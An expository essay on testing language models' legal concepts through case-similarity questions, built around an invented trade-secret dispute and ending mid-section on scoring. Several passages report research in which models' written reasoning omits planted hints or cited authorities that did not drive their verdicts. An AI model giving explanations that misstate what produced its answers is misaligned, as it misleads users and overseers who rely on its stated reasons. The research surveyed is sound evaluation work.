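# Case-similarity judgments as a test of an AI model's legal concepts

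## Precedent, analogy and what a similarity test asks

A case-similarity judgment identifies which earlier court decision is most like the current dispute. Lawyers make these judgments constantly, and researchers can ask a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to make them too. One answer reveals little, but a researcher may be able to work out which facts the model treats as legally important from the pattern of its answers across a well-chosen set of cases.

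In an invented trade secret dispute, a company that makes coatings for medical implants kept a formula on a shared drive that every employee could open. One of its chemists left for a competitor, the competitor soon began selling a matching coating, and the company sued. The law protects a trade secret, meaning valuable business information, only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Two earlier decisions look relevant. In the first, which reads much like the new dispute, another coatings maker lost a formula to a competitor through a departing chemist. But that company had limited access to the drive to four named people, and it won because the court thought it had guarded its secret. In the second, a chain of bakeries kept its supplier prices in a binder on an open shelf, and a manager took a copy to a rival. The chain lost because it had let every employee read the prices.

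The coatings precedent is closer in industry and vocabulary, but a lawyer would probably pick the bakery precedent, at least if the parties are fighting over whether the company protected its formula. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, assembled nearly 7,000 short passages on a similar pattern. The industry, the kind of information and the style of narration change while one legally significant fact, such as the absence of security measures, stays the same. They took those facts from a catalogue of 26 "factors" in trade-secret law, which are typical fact patterns that each favour one side.

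### How earlier cases bear on new ones

A precedent is an earlier decision on a disputed point of law that carries authority in later cases. Most cases set no precedent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* points out, because the parties agree about the law and dispute only the facts. When a court does settle a legal question, its ruling on the law, called the holding or *ratio decidendi*, has authority over later courts, but its incidental remarks do not. The holding of the bakery precedent might be that an owner who leaves information accessible to all staff has not protected it as a secret.

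A material fact is one that can change the legal result or the reach of a precedent. Open access, unlike the bread, was a material fact in the bakery precedent. Surface similarity is likeness in wording, setting or parties that has no legal weight in the dispute, and the coatings precedent has plenty of it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) attributes a precedent's force to shared material facts, which determine whether the earlier rule applies.

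Courts rarely label their holdings, though, and the same facts can be described narrowly or broadly. In a famous case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The important fact about the ginger beer could be that it was a drink, something people consume, an article for human use, or anything that can injure people if made carelessly. All these descriptions are true, but each extends the precedent to a different range of later cases. The bakery precedent can also be described narrowly or broadly, and someone who reads it as a decision about binders on shelves will see no connection with a shared drive.

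Even when a new dispute falls within the holding, a court may distinguish the precedent, which means declining to follow it because a factual difference justifies another result. Suppose every employee of the coatings company had signed a confidentiality agreement and nobody at the bakeries had. A court could then rule that an owner who leaves information open to its whole staff keeps its protection if they have all promised secrecy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two formal limits on distinguishing: the new ruling must retain the elements of the old holding, and it must be consistent with the old result. This ruling meets both, because it still concerns information left open to the whole staff and the bakeries would still lose.

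Courts use analogy when no holding quite covers the new facts. A court may treat the new dispute like an earlier one because the reason behind the earlier decision applies to both. Analogies are not binding, and they vary in strength. They also depend on the legal issue. A knife is like a gun if the issue is weapons, but like a teaspoon if the issue is cutlery. So the question "which case is more similar?" is incomplete unless it specifies the legal issue. If the implant company's opponent argued instead that a coating formula is not the kind of information that can be a trade secret, the coatings precedent might well be the better match.

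Opposing lawyers exploit this. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) describes how CATO, an early computer model of trade-secret argument, divides an argument into three steps: one side cites the most relevant precedent, the other distinguishes it or cites a counterexample, and the first side replies. The implant company would cite the coatings precedent. The competitor would answer that the company in that case had restricted its drive, and would cite the bakeries precedent.

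The effect of winning that argument varies by legal system. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a lower court must either follow or distinguish a binding decision of a higher one. China is not a common-law country, but its courts have had to search for similar cases in certain kinds of dispute since July 2020, according to the Library of Congress note *China* (2020). The official guidance, quoted in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Relevance Judgments in Legal Case Retrieval* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2024), defines similar cases by their basic facts, the points in dispute and the questions of legal application. Rules of May 2024, whose main articles are translated in *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation* (Wininger, 2024), went further and required judges to search a national case database and refer to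 similar cases in it. Judges may borrow the reasoning of those cases but may not use them as the legal basis of a judgment.

Observers disagree about how strongly the top tier of Chinese "guiding cases" constrains judges. The Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Firm Guiding Hand of the Supreme People's Court and Administrative Cases* cites a former judge who calls them binding in practice. In *Rethinking China's emerging case law system*, Xu (2025) rejects that view after examining more than 10,000 judgments from 2019 to 2021.

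### Concept structure

A model's concept structure consists of the distinctions it draws between cases and how much each one affects its choices. This definition is behavioural and leaves open whether the model understands law in any richer sense.

Suppose a model compares cases on only two points, access and industry, and that a difference in access counts 3 while a difference in industry counts 1. The coatings precedent differs from the new dispute only in access, so its distance is 3. The bakery precedent differs only in industry, so its distance is 1, and the model picks it as more similar. If the two weights were swapped, the model would pick the coatings precedent. A single answer therefore shows only which weight is larger. To find out how much larger, a researcher has to add minor differences to the bakery precedent (another kind of information, a smaller firm, an older dispute) until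 the model switches. A real model may not add up differences this way, and the weights should shift with the legal issue.

Listing differences is a separate skill from weighing them. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of trade-secret cases written as lists of factors. All the models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found every difference that might undermine the comparison. The researchers then asked for only the significant differences, meaning those that one side can emphasise and the other cannot explain away. The five models that reason step by step before answering produced the complete correct set in only 11% to 34% of cases. One wrong item made the whole answer count as wrong, and the models date from 2025. The cases also came with a chart of which factors support which legal concerns, so the experiment tested whether models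 could apply the weights they were given, not which weights they would use on their own.

When Ma and colleagues used ChatGPT to judge whether Chinese criminal cases were relevant to each other, it sometimes gave too much weight to trivial facts unless it had detailed expert guidance. For example, it judged a car theft and a wallet theft irrelevant to each other because the stolen objects were different. For a lawyer, the shared fact of theft would normally matter more than the object. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, argue more generally that legal comparison requires an evaluative judgment about which similarities count, and that software that retrieves cases by textual similarity can miss them. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of tests for AI in judicial work, includes a task that addresses this difficulty by asking a model to pick the pertinent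 precedents from a batch that a search system might return.

Checking whether a model gets the verdicts right reveals very little about how it groups cases. Suppose two systems have studied the bakery precedent and another case in which a toy maker lost after showing its secret mechanism at a public trade fair. Both systems correctly report that the owner loses in each. The first groups the two cases together as examples of carelessness. The second separates them, because the bakery chain exposed its prices to its own staff, while the toy maker's mechanism was no longer secret from anyone. Both systems then learn that signed confidentiality agreements can protect an owner who gave the whole staff access. In a new case, a manufacturer displayed its design at a trade fair, but all its employees had signed such agreements. The first system may well decide for the manufacturer, since it has learned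 that agreements make up for carelessness. The second will not, because a promise by employees does not undo a public display.

The same divergence occurs within law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a rule that consent to sex is invalid when a man obtains it by impersonating the woman's husband. One rationale is that marriage involves intimacy with a particular person. Another is that sex with the impersonator is adultery, a different kind of act from the one she agreed to. Judges who accept different rationales will decide the husband case the same way, but they will disagree when the man impersonates a boyfriend.

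Correct verdicts on familiar cases are therefore weak evidence that a system will judge unfamiliar ones correctly. Similarity questions can reveal the divergence before either system meets a case on which their verdicts differ. For example, the two systems would probably answer differently if asked whether the toy maker's case is more like the bakeries' or more like that of an inventor who published a design in a magazine.

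### Putting the question to a language model

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Its abilities depend on billions of numerical settings learned in training, and nobody wrote its legal concepts down in a list that an auditor could read.

One response is to examine a model's internal numerical states as it processes a passage. Zhang and Ashley trained simple classifiers on these states, and the classifiers could tell almost perfectly whether any of the 26 factors was present. But a classifier given only the passage's words and word pairs did nearly as well. The result shows that the internal states contain information about the factors, but it doesn't separate the legal fact from the language that usually expresses it.

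In a behavioural probe, the researcher varies a model's input, records the output, and infers from the changes what the model gives weight to. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports experiments of this kind on refund, warranty and claim requests in customer service, decided under written policies. Each model saw similar past requests along with the decisions on them. On close calls, the recorded outcomes made all three models more likely to decide the same way. The facts of the same past cases shifted decisions in the opposite direction in both models tested for that effect. A researcher who had only shown outcomes and facts together would have measured their combined effect and could have mistaken it for a weak influence. The requests were not lawsuits, but the finding suggests writing similarity questions with some care, since showing a precedent's outcome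 may draw a model towards the precedent or away from it for reasons unrelated to its facts.

Similarity questions come in three main formats. In an anchored triplet, the researcher presents a reference case and two candidates and asks which candidate is more like the reference, as in the implant dispute with its two precedents. In an odd-one-out triplet, the researcher presents three cases without a reference, and the model names the one that differs most from the other two. In a ranking task, the model ranks several precedents by their similarity to a new case. A similarity ordering is the full set of "more like this than that" answers that a model or a person gives about a collection of cases.

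The question is whether similarity orderings reveal the legal concepts a model uses, without relying on its explanations. A model that picks the bakery precedent will readily explain that both owners left their information open to the whole staff. That explanation is legally sound, but it may not match the process that produced the choice. The choice alone is also ambiguous, because the model may have given weight to open access or may have matched the words "every employee could", which appear in the descriptions of both the shared drive and the binder.

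## Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of its concepts

Stated reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the explanation a model writes before or with its answer. It is faithful if it names the factors that produced the answer and correctly describes how they did so. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use roughly this definition in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They expect an explanation to cover only the internal computations that affected the answer.

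A model's explanation can be legally sound without giving the model's actual reason, which makes it unfaithful. For example, a model might pick the bakery precedent only because of the matching words "every employee could", but explain the choice in terms of open access.

The text alone can't show whether a model's stated reasons produced its answer, so researchers change something and check whether the answer changes. If open access decided the choice, then restricting access in the new case should alter it. Researchers can also delete a step from the model's reasoning or insert a mistake, then let the model continue from there. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one, because models often compute along several routes at once. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answered 12 for the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 =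 12 × 12" from its reasoning.

Many researchers skip such tests. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 21.7% of the papers treated a model's chain of thought as an account of what the model had computed.

### Planted hints

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position on the next question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the pattern never appeared in the models' explanations, which gave substantive reasons for the wrong answers. In the same year Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it and paraphrased it. They found that how much the answers depended on the reasoning varied a lot from task to task, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

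Those models are obsolete, but newer reasoning models, which write out a long deliberation before answering, also often omit what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave two of them questions containing planted hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

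Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose trained weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. The worst model acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time and the best 89.9%. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the models acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a keyword count in which 87.5% of the models' deliberations acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user did.

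These percentages depend partly on how faithfulness is measured. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint test itself, arguing that a short text has to leave things out and that an omission is not a falsehood. They found that in some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures. They also found that with more computation at the time of answering, models mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings.

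That is a fair defence of the models, but an explanation with innocent omissions is still an incomplete guide to a model's legal concepts. If the parties' industry influenced the choice of precedent and the model left it out of its explanation for brevity, a reader will conclude that industry had no influence.

Another comparison suggests that a model's stated reasoning can be only loosely connected to its answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) collected questions on which the same model gave opposite answers under two experimental conditions. It then removed the passages that credited the answer to a source and compared the remaining reasoning. Pairs of reasoning that led to opposite answers were 96% as similar as pairs that led to the same answer. The exception was GPT-4o, whose reasoning changed along with its answer.

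### Swapping the legal authority

Legal explanations are easier to test because they name an authority, such as a statute or a precedent, that supposedly governs the result. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts of a case fixed, replaced the authority the model was asked about with an unrelated one, and checked whether the verdict changed.

In one illustration, prison staff read a prisoner's medical letters without consent. The model has to decide whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether the same facts violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the articles should find a violation of Article 8 and probably none of Article 3.

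They tested seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters (the numerical settings learned in training) on four benchmarks. One contains human rights cases like the prisoner's. In another, the model reads a US Supreme Court opinion and decides whether it belongs to a given area of law, such as criminal procedure, so the "authority" is a topic. In ContractNLI, the model decides whether a confidentiality agreement contains a certain obligation. In CaseHOLD, it reads an excerpt from a US decision with the holding blanked out and must pick the right holding from five. They normally gave each model thirty cases per condition.

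The prompt told the models to reason step by step and name the authority they relied on, and they named the correct one in 66.7% to 100% of answers. Their verdicts were much less responsive to the authority. Replacing it changed 30.0% to 76.7% of verdicts on the two court benchmarks, 43.3% to 50.0% on ContractNLI, and 0.0% to 21.7% of choices on CaseHOLD. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is weak evidence that the verdict depends on it.

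The raw gap does not establish that conclusion, because the correct verdict can be the same under two authorities. If prison staff had handled the letters properly, there would be no violation of either article, and a model that answered "no violation" both times would be correct. Sadhu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases in which the correct answers differ, so that a perfect model would change its verdict every time. They did not run the 70-billion-parameter model on these cases.

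| Benchmark | Verdicts changed, original sample | Verdicts changed where the correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights cases (5 models) | 31.0% to 58.6% | 21.4% to 53.3% |
| Supreme Court topics (5 models) | 30.0% to 60.0% | 33.3% to 66.7% |
| ContractNLI (6 models) | 43.3% to 50.0% | 50.0% to 66.7% |

The models still missed many of the changes, although ContractNLI supplied at most twelve usable cases per model. But even a model that applies whichever article it is given will miss some changes if it makes mistakes. If it gets 80% of such questions right, with independent errors, it will answer both questions correctly 64% of the time and both incorrectly 4% of the time, so its verdict will change in 68% of cases. A model that chose each verdict by coin toss would change its verdict in half of them.

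Qwen3-8B answered 88.9% of the original human rights questions correctly, so by the same arithmetic its answer should have changed in about 80% of cases. It changed in only 48.1%. Ordinary error probably does not explain a shortfall that large, unless the model is much worse on the substitute article than on the original one. More likely, the facts tend to lead it to the same verdict whichever article it is asked about.

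The authority also had some effect. On the human rights cases, swapping it changed more of every model's verdicts than rewording the question without changing its meaning, which changed 13.8% to 23.3%. The result for a placeholder authority with no legal standing is harder to interpret, because the placeholder changed two models' verdicts more often than the real substitute did.

For CaseHOLD, the researchers changed only the name of the cited precedent, to "Doe v. Roe", and kept the surrounding text and the five candidate holdings the same. An unchanged answer may well be correct, since the excerpt can contain everything needed to pick the right holding. A lawyer would read the bakery precedent the same way with the bakery's name removed. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the other three benchmarks, so the 0.0% at the bottom of the range should carry little weight.

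The experiment has other limits. With thirty cases per condition, the margins of error often span 20 points or more, and most differences between the models could be due to chance. All seven models are far behind the strongest ones of late 2026. The naming rate is high partly because the prompt required an authority, and the models typically restated it in their opening sentence. So the study supports the modest claim that when a model of this kind mentions a legal authority, we learn little about whether a different authority would have changed the verdict. The same doubt applies to a similarity explanation that mentions open access, until somebody edits the facts to see whether the judgment changes.

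### When explanations do help

The best evidence that a model's stated reasons are informative comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. If a model says it suspects heart disease because of a patient's age, the observer should be better at guessing its answer for a similar but younger patient.

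A model first answered a question and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guessed the first model's answer to another question that differed in at most two features, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The researchers used 7,000 such pairs of questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. They tested explanations from 18 models and used five models as predictors. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

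Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, it has gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the score is 30%. Every model's explanations improved accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

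Stated reasons therefore carry real information. To test how much of it is self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The score fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. A model's own explanation does seem to contain some information about the model that an outsider's lacks, but roughly nine-tenths of the benefit would have come from any competent account of why someone might give that answer. In law, the respectable reasons for a choice are well known, so I expect a borrowed explanation to sound at least as good as the model's own.

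Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors into guessing wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so the principle it had cited, though reasonable, did not determine its choice.

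The scores also varied by subject, from 42.8% on diabetes to 6.0% on moral dilemmas. None of the datasets was legal, and most presented a short list of features, whereas a court decision has pages of prose. Comparing precedents involves contestable judgments about what matters, so it may be closer to the dilemmas than to the diabetes cases, though the data don't test this. Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 also reports that the model's written reasoning reflects its subsequent behaviour well. That is encouraging for monitoring what a model is about to do, but a plan can predict an action without revealing which facts led to the plan.

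### How asking for reasons can change the choice

An explanation may misdescribe a choice, and asking for an explanation may also change the choice. Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999) found this second effect in human participants in *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*.

Participants read pairs of short stories and rated how well they matched, from 1 to 5. In one story, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk gives him some feathers for his arrows, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. A true analogy keeps the plot but changes the characters. In this version, a country survives a missile attack, sells the attacker some of its computers, and receives a promise of peace. A surface match keeps the bird and the hunter but changes the plot. The bird gives away her feathers, and the hunter then kills her with an arrow that carries them.

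Before rating each pair, some participants wrote down their reasons, some wrote out the first story from memory, and others did a crossword. In the first experiment, with 72 people, those who gave reasons rated the matches higher overall, averaging 3.8, against 3.4 for the crossword group. The rise was similar in the second experiment, with 128 people. Ratings may have risen because the written reasons listed far more similarities than differences.

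A general rise in ratings would not matter in an anchored triplet, because it would lift both candidates. But giving reasons also made people slightly worse at telling true analogies from surface matches. In the second experiment, the crossword group rated true analogies 3.9 and surface matches 2.8, while the group that gave reasons rated them 3.9 and 3.5. Sieck and colleagues suggest that a shared plot is hard to put into words, so people write about surface details such as the birds and the arrows, and those details then count for more. The effect on discrimination was small and reached statistical significance only in the second experiment.

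Language models may not share this weakness, but giving reasons can also affect their choices. A model generates each word from all the text before it, including its own. If it has just written that both companies make coatings and both lost a formula through a departing chemist, those sentences are part of the input when it chooses between the precedents. The reasons could make the choice better or worse, but in both cases a researcher who asks for them first is measuring the choice the model makes after giving reasons. It is safer to ask for the choice alone, then request an explanation in a separate message.

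Asking a reasoning model for a bare choice avoids trusting its reasoning but does not remove it. The model deliberates before it answers, even if the researcher asks for a single word, and the user may never see the deliberation. Putting reasons into words may therefore distort the choice before the model answers "bakery".

How serious this problem is depends on how much a model relies on its written reasoning to reach an answer. Barez and colleagues discuss evidence that models need their intermediate steps on complex tasks, in which case the written reasoning is part of how they reach the answer. They also describe experiments in which meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, improved performance on some tasks, so extra text can help even when its content explains nothing. Anthropic's researchers found that reasoning was less faithful on the harder of their two question sets, which seems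 to conflict with the first finding. But their hints gave the answer away, so the models did not need to work it out. A model may often be able to choose between two short case summaries just as easily without deliberation.

Some models let the user switch deliberation off, so a researcher can compare their answers to the same triplets with and without it. If a model picks the bakery precedent with deliberation and the coatings precedent without it, deliberation has changed the weight it gives to open access or to industry. Neither answer is the model's "real" one. A lawyer who uses the model with deliberation on needs the similarity ordering from that setting, whether or not the deliberation accurately describes how the model arrived at it.

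## How a case-similarity test is built and scored

A case-similarity test starts with a collection of cases from one area of law. Most comparisons in a mix of thefts, divorces and patent disputes would be trivial or meaningless, so *CAIL2019-SCM* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) draws every case in its Chinese dataset from disputes over private loans. The cases also have to differ in the facts being tested. If every owner in a set of trade-secret cases had let all its staff see the information, the model's answers couldn't show how much weight it gives to access.

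### Preparing the cases

Court opinions differ greatly in length and contain clues unrelated to the facts, so a researcher reduces each one to a short statement of facts. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, did something close to this with 500 US federal appeals that judges had decided two to one. They left out very short opinions, because those cases tend to be decided on simple procedural points, and very long ones, because they are hard to summarise. They then used OpenAI's o1 model to condense each opinion into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, about 665 words in all. They told it to change the names of people and organisations and not to hint at who had won.

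A similarity test should also omit the arguments, because they show the model which facts matter, and the researcher wants to see which facts the model picks out itself. It should omit citations because a judge who cites an earlier case has already declared it relevant. It should omit outcomes because, as in the customer-service experiments, a recorded outcome can influence a model separately from the facts.

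However, a summary reflects its writer's judgment about which facts matter. Someone who considers the parties' industry irrelevant will leave it out, and no model can then give it weight. The three models Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compared agreed with each other on 70% to 79% of answers but with the courts on only 46% to 54%, possibly because the summaries tilted some questions towards one side. It is safer to record the same points for every case (the kind of information, who had access, what the staff had signed, how the information got out, the industry) and have a lawyer check each summary against the opinion. The model under test should not write the summaries, because they would then already reflect its judgments about which facts matter.

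### Cases the model already knows

US federal opinions are free to copy and available on several websites, so Blair-Stanek and Van Durme assume that models have almost certainly seen them in training, and changed the names for that reason. New names do little to disguise a famous case, since anyone who has studied law will recognise the snail in the ginger beer whatever the manufacturer is called. A model that recognises a case may also remember textbooks that discuss it alongside another, and pick that other case for that reason. Its choice could then match the lawyers' choice and still be little evidence of how it would compare two disputes that nobody has written about.

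One remedy is to use decisions published after the model's training data ends, with web search switched off. The supply is limited, and researchers need a new set for each new model. Invented cases avoid that problem and let the researcher control every fact, but they tend to be tidier than real ones and reflect their author's ideas about which facts matter.

A researcher can also estimate how much memory contributes to the model's agreement with lawyers. One way is to show the model the anonymised facts in a separate conversation, ask it to name the case, and drop any case it identifies. Another is to invent cases with the same legal pattern as famous ones. If the model agrees with lawyers much more often on the famous versions, memory probably explains part of that agreement. The lawyers need the same check because they recognise famous cases too.

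### Four ways to ask

| Format | What the model does | Questions needed to cover 30 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored triplet | Picks which of two candidates is more like a reference case | 12,180 |
| Odd-one-out triplet | Picks which of three cases differs most from the other two | 4,060 |
| Pairwise rating | Rates how similar two cases are, for example from 1 to 7 | 435 |
| Ranking task | Orders precedents by similarity to a reference case | 30, if each ranking includes all 29 other cases |

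The anchored triplet most resembles legal practice, where opposing lawyers offer a judge rival precedents for the same dispute. It shows which candidate case is more similar to the anchor case, but not whether either is very similar to it.

*VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) describes the odd-one-out question as a choice of the most similar pair among three items. One answer therefore gives as much information as two anchored answers. If a model picks the toy maker's case as the odd one out from a set that also contains the implant dispute and the bakery precedent, it has judged that the implant dispute and the bakery case are each more like the other than like the toy maker's case. But the question has no reference case, so there is no dispute to decide, and each pair may be alike on a different legal issue.

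Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, treat the two triplet formats as equivalent. They compared odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people with anchored answers from 77 models, all about everyday objects such as lions and banjos. To support treating the formats as equivalent, they fitted maps to one set of anchored human answers with two algorithms and got almost identical results. This is good evidence that the choice of algorithm matters little, but it doesn't show that people answer the two kinds of question consistently, let alone that they do so for legal cases.

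Ratings need far fewer questions than triplets, and they can record that no precedent is close. But people use scales differently. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators assessed analyses of human rights cases. They disagreed in only 11 of 240 instances about whether a step of the analysis was present, but their exact scores on a 1-to-5 scale varied more. All three still ranked the experimental settings in the same order.

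A ranking of five precedents contains ten comparisons and requires the reader to read only six cases. But long lists are hard to rank carefully, and a ranking forces the answers to be consistent. If asked about the cases in separate triplets, a model might put the bakery case ahead of the toy maker's, the toy maker's ahead of the coatings case, and the coatings case ahead of the bakery's. A ranking would hide this circle, which would suggest that the model is not applying a single standard of similarity.

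The test format can also change which concepts a model appears to have. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues tested people and GPT-3 on the same 30 names of tools and reptiles, using anchored triplets, ratings and lists of features. For people, the similarities estimated with one method accounted for 72% to 96% of the variation in those estimated with another. GPT-3's ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in its triplet answers. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but repeating part of a test in a second format is an easy precaution.

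### Which triplets to ask

With *n* cases, any of the *n* can be the reference, and the remaining cases form (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 pairs of candidates. The number of anchored triplets is therefore

*n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) ÷ 2

A set of 30 cases yields 30 × 29 × 28 ÷ 2 = 12,180 possible questions, and a set of 100 yields 485,100. A lawyer who spent two minutes on each question would need 406 hours for the 30 cases, so researchers ask only a sample.

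A sample of triplets can be enough because the answers constrain each other. *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019) recommends starting with about *d* × *n* × log₂(*n*) triplets, where *n* is the number of items and *d* is the number of independent ways in which they vary. Nobody knows *d* in advance for legal cases, but thirty cases would need about 440 triplets if they vary in three ways and about 1,470 if they vary in ten. The formula describes how the requirement grows and ignores constant multipliers, so researchers usually collect more. Suresh and colleagues collected 3,600 answers about their 30 words.

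Choosing triplets at random is hard to beat in practice. The alternative is to have a program pick the most informative question after each answer, and *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning* (2019) develops a method of this kind for rankings. But *Estimation of perceptual scales* reports that random choice outperformed all of the many selection schemes its researchers had tried over the years, and *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings* (2019) reports that elaborate schemes often bring no significant gain. One likely reason is that the questions a program rates as most informative are often close calls, which get the least reliable answers.

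Those findings are about recovering an overall pattern of similarity. A legal researcher often has a narrower question, such as whether open access outweighs a shared industry, and few random triplets will set the two against each other as clearly as the implant dispute does. A good test can include both random and designed triplets and score them separately, because agreement on hand-picked hard questions is not comparable with agreement on random ones.

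### Which kind of similarity

Studdiford and colleagues asked which of two items was "most similar" to a third. With that wording, the coatings precedent is a valid answer in the implant dispute, because surface similarity counts too. A researcher who counted it as a legal error would be grading the model on legal similarity, which it wasn't specifically asked to judge.

The wording "legally similar" rules out surface similarity but doesn't specify which issue is in dispute, so the model has to work that out. If it still picks the coatings precedent, it may be giving weight to the industry, or it may be treating a different issue as the one in dispute.

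The researcher can remove that ambiguity by asking which precedent is more similar for deciding whether the company took reasonable steps to protect its formula. The answer then depends more directly on how the model weighs facts within that issue. But the model no longer has to identify the relevant issue, which is part of a lawyer's work, and the phrase "reasonable steps" is a cue to look at facts about security.

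Comparing answers to all three wordings is more informative than using only one. A model that picks the coatings precedent for "similar" and the bakery precedent for "legally similar" can separate general resemblance from legal relevance, at least here. If it switches to the bakery precedent only when the question names the issue, it can probably apply the issue but did not identify it on its own.

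Lawyers should get the same wording and materials as the model. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), human annotators read a court's opinion together with the dissent, and every model agreed with them more when it also read the two together. The experiment allowed the answer "hard to say", which models used more on questions that divided the annotators. A similarity test could offer that option for precedents that seem equally close. The researcher would then have to decide how to score a model's "hard to say" when a lawyer made a definite choice. In the experiment, this was the most common kind of mismatch for most of the models.

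### Recording the choice

The quickest method is to record one answer per question, with the candidates in shuffled order, but a single answer can be a fluke. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked each of their questions 20 times with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. Claude 3.5 still gave mixed answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. These models date from 2024, and the questions had divided real judges, so newer models may well be steadier on easier comparisons.

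Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how often it picks each case, which indicates how strong its preference is. A model that picks the bakery precedent 14 times out of 20 has a weaker preference than one that picks it every time. But 20 repetitions cost 20 times as much to run, and a result of 14 has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Repetition also doesn't correct a consistent bias.

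Token probabilities can give a graded answer in one run. Before a model writes a token (a word or piece of a word), it assigns a probability to every token it could write. If it assigns 0.6 to "A", for the bakery precedent, and 0.3 to "B", for the coatings precedent, the bakery answer is twice as probable. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) uses this kind of comparison on 41 open-weight models.

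The method can fail without any visible sign. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a multiple-choice question and asked them to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Several models started by answering the quoted question, so their most likely first token was a letter. In one example, the five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about five in a trillion. The scoring program compared those probabilities anyway, and for three Qwen3 models the resulting forecasts were no better than chance. Those forecasts improved modestly when the researchers supplied the opening words of the reply.

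A case summary that ends with a question could cause the same problem. The researcher should check that the permitted answers receive most of the probability and that they begin with different tokens. If "Case 1" and "Case 2" both start with the token "Case", the first token can't distinguish them.

Many services do not reveal these probabilities. According to *MORABLES* (2025), OpenAI's service showed the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and the reasoning models in that study offered nothing similar. Microsoft's 2025 documentation lists token probabilities and temperature as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models. Users in a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, describe similar restrictions on newer models, with inconsistent exceptions when reasoning is off.

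Even where the probabilities are available, once a model has reasoned they measure how firmly its answer follows from that particular reasoning. If it has just written that the bakery precedent is closer, the probability of "bakery" as the final answer will be near 100%. On another run, its reasoning might favor the coatings precedent, and the probability of that answer would be just as high. With reasoning models, a researcher therefore has to repeat the question and count how often the model chooses each precedent.

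### Scoring the model against lawyers

Suppose a model and a lawyer answer the same 20 anchored triplets and make the same choice on 15. Their percentage agreement is 75%. Guessing would produce about 50%, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

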